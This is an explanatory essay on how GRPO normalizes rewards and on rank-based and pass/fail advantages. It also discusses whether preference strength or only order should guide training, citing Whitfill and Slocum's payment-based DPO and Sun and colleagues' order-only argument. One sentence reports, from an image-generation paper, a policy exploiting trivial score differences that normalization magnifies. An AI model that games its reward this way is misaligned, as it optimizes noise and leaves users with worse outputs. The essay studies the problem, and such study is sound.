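Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

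$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. *MO-GRPO* (2025) contains a proof that multiplying the rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the advantage. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of 10, 20 and 30.

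The table shows the advantages for three groups of rewards under GRPO and three alternatives. In the last row, a reward of 5 or more counts as a pass, and GRPO then normalizes the passes and failures.

| Method | Rewards 1, 2, 3 | Rewards 10, 20, 30 | Rewards 1, 2, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | −1, 0, 1 | −10, 0, 10 | −3, −2, 5 |
| GRPO | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | −0.8, −0.6, 1.4 |
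| Ranks, spaced from −2 to 2 | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Pass/fail, then GRPO | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.7, −0.7, 1.4 |

GRPO keeps the relative sizes of reward gaps between answers to the same prompt, so it can treat one answer as slightly better than another and a third as much better. It doesn't preserve how gaps on different prompts compare. With two answers per prompt, the size of the gap is lost too. The better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1, so the update is equally strong whether the worse answer contains a spelling mistake or recommends a dangerous dose. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in this case the method depends only on which answer has the higher reward.

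Dividing by a small spread can also magnify noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes groups in which all the images score nearly the same. Normalization turns the trivial differences into full-sized advantages, and the policy learns to exploit them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation systems, in which an item's reward is the share of 40 people who named it. If one answer in a group of eight contains an item that one person named and the other seven answers score zero, that answer gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. The paper calls this a worst case, and one of its models trained without trouble on such rewards.

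Subtracting the group's mean score also discards the zero point, as penalised training does. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that if most answers in a group are wrong, a wrong answer that scores slightly above the average gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The paper argues that training should never reinforce a failed answer. This seems too strict for hard tasks, where a less bad answer may be a step towards a good one. A developer who wants to apply the rule also needs a threshold for failure, which pairwise choices don't supply.

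Some variants keep more of the scale. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the three methods differ in how they handle the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it (the first row of the table), and DAPO drops groups in which it is zero.

### Pass/fail rewards

A pass/fail reward records only whether an answer meets a threshold and discards all other information about degree. According to *Learning from Failures* (2026), GRPO gives every failed answer in a group the same negative advantage, even if one has a small slip in its last step and another is nonsense. If all the answers in a group pass or all fail, the advantages are instead zero, so eight good answers have the same effect on training as eight bad ones.

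How much a prompt counts then depends on its pass rate. If half the answers pass, GRPO gives the passes an advantage of 1 and the failures −1. If one in ten passes, the passing answer gets 3 and the failures get −0.33, and the average size of the advantages falls from 1 to 0.6. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) concludes that prompts with middling pass rates dominate training. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the imbalance is larger, with average sizes of 0.5 and 0.18. A prompt's influence doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about the answer in either case.

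Using several thresholds can restore some of the lost degrees. *ODRPO* (2026) splits a graded reward into a series of pass/fail questions, such as whether an answer earned at least a 2 or at least a 3, and normalizes each one separately. It then adds the results, weighting each by the distance between neighbouring grades. This suits judgements such as "good" and "very good", but whoever assigned numbers to the grades still determines those distances.

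### Training on ranks alone

If the distances between scores are unreliable, training might do better without them. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing GRPO's advantages with values based only on rank. The best of eight answers gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of the scores is their most reliable part.

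They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model with each method, using public reward models. GPT-5 then compared the resulting policies after equal numbers of training steps. With the largest model, the policy trained on ranks won an average of 57% of comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

Part of this advantage may come from larger updates. The advantages of eight ranked answers have a root-mean-square size of 1.31, compared with 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues connect the faster training to stronger gradients. An early rank-trained policy, chosen because its validation reward matched that of GRPO's final policy, won 50% to 53% of the time against that final policy. Ranks therefore seem to speed up training more than they improve the result. Scaling GRPO's advantages up by a factor of 1.31 would have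 been a useful control.

*G3PO* (2026) has since adopted the rank formula for reward models trained on preferences. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, at first kept the ordinary normalization because ranks discard information about preference strength. The experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that the information current reward models provide about preference strength within a prompt has little value. They can't show whether differences *between* prompts are valuable, because GRPO had already removed those.

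### Why order cannot settle every trade-off

The strongest theoretical argument for using degree concerns trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can find the most preferred policy in every case. In their three-prompt example, policy 1 corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and policy 2 improves the spelling or style of the other two answers. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, policy 1 is far better overall, but policy 2 is preferred on two of the three prompts.

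The proof needs only two prompts:

1. Suppose a developer must choose between two policies. Policy 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and policy 2 gives the better answer to the second.
2. One possible developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers policy 1. Another cares more about the second and prefers policy 2. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt.
3. Both developers would therefore give identical labels, however many comparisons they made.
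4. A training method that sees only the labels must choose the same policy for both, so it is wrong for one of them.

These trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of DPO, which trains a policy directly on choices. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem assumes that labels contain no errors. If error rates depend on the size of the gap, as Sun and colleagues assume in their convergence result, the two developers in the proof could produce different data. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to learning gaps from noisy choices is a separate argument.

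The theorem would still apply if error-free labels also compared answers to different prompts. Suppose the two answers to one prompt are worth 0 and 3, and the two answers to another are worth 4 and 6. Moving from the worse answer to the better one gains 3 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. If the last value were 8 instead of 6, the gain on the second prompt would be 4, making it the larger of the two, but the order of all four answers would be the same. The labels would have to compare the gains as well as the answers to show which gain is larger.

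Even complete knowledge of someone's preferences between policies doesn't fully determine the reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Preferences between policies therefore fix a common unit for all prompts but leave the zero point for each prompt arbitrary. Penalised training likewise uses the common unit but not the zero points. A policy must give some answer to every prompt, so it makes no difference whether the answers to one prompt are all better than the answers to another.

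*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also treats the strength of preferences as missing information, and notes that if developers knew it, they could compute each response's value and train on that.

### Training a policy on payments

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to train on how much labellers would pay for the better answer. They adapt DPO so that the change in the odds of two answers matches the payment $w$:

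$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\approx w.$$

Training uses the earlier formula for odds, with a payment in place of the score gap, and minimizes the squared difference between the formula's two sides. With unlimited accurate payments, maximizing the average of the rewards learned this way provably always finds the preferred policy, provided that each dollar is worth the same.

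In the first experiment, two policies differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each policy as a whole. Each training method produced a mix of the two policies, which counted as correct if it put more weight on a policy that the labeller liked at least as much as the other. Training on payments was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments was correct 91.7% of the time and training on choices 33.3%. These two figures add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as correct when the labeller liked the policies equally.

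The gain is real in this sample but hard to generalize. With three prompts, training on choices roughly follows the majority, which was usually enough. The same labellers gave both the payments and the overall verdict, so they may have reached the verdict by adding up their own payments. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several labelling setups and expanded the one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the difference.

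The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either on the exact differences between the reward model's scores or only on which score was higher. Training on differences achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after more than 14,000. It helped most on pairs with large differences in score. This shows what perfectly accurate payments could achieve. But no person can state differences so exactly, and the simulated choices contained none of the errors from which a Bradley-Terry model learns how large the differences are.

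The third experiment used the payments people actually gave. The table shows how often each policy's implicit scores favoured the better answer on held-out pairs.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
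| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

As the theory predicts, training on payments hardly changed how many pairs the policy got right, but it shifted the policy's successes towards pairs that labellers cared about and away from those about style. The payment-trained policy won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while the other policy won 3.8%.

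The evidence is fragile, though. When the answers differed in substance, both policies favoured the worse one more often than not. The style figures would fit a sample as small as nine pairs, with six right in one case and five in the other. The results also depend heavily on the penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in the table, overall accuracy was about 51% for both methods. At 0.01 it was 50% for choices and 65% for payments, and at 0.25 it was 34% for both, far below chance. Payments did better than choices on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, which is encouraging, but such large changes in accuracy suggest that some of the differences come from unstable training.

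### The case for order alone

Sun and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Any increasing function of the true reward would do, even if it predicted choice frequencies badly. Accurate probabilities are harder to learn than an accurate order, so developers could use a wider range of methods if they needed only the order.

Sun and colleagues tested this in more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, comparing Bradley-Terry models with classifiers that predict whether a single response will win. The classifiers generally selected better responses and coped better with wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They judged every reward model by best-of-N, choosing from 500 responses, because this method needs no tuning and training a policy for each run would have taken too much compute.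 Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so the experiments don't test whether order is enough for penalised training.

Their argument extends to a policy that can choose freely on every prompt. Without a penalty, such a policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes instead that improving one answer may mean accepting a worse answer to another prompt. Real training is closer to this second case, because a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move and the same weights produce every answer.

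Information about degree can help in training a reward model even if best-of-N will use only the order of the model's scores. If the model is bound to misrank some pairs, it is better for it to misrank two phrasings than a safe dose and a dangerous one. A loss that gives more weight to large differences could help the model avoid the more serious errors.

### Comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators have trouble telling which is better. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and Sun and colleagues prove that this makes the labels more accurate under fairly general conditions. For example, if annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and the average quality of answers varies between prompts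 as much as quality varies within them, they would label 72.5% of different-prompt pairs correctly.

With 40,000 simulated labels, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt answers were close in quality. It mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst.

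The simulated annotator was a reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt. People may find it much harder to say whether a recipe is better than a condolence message, and might find the two incommensurable. More accurate labels also aren't always more informative about degree, because when one answer is obviously better, the label gives little indication of how much better it is.

Cross-prompt comparisons provide a common scale, which helps a developer filter a dataset by a single threshold, but penalised training can't use it. To settle trade-offs, a developer would have to ask which of two *improvements* matters more, for example correcting the dose in one answer or the spelling in another. Payments are one way to ask this. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each prompt, so a developer who collected such labels and then trained with GRPO would discard the comparison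 between prompts that they were meant to provide.
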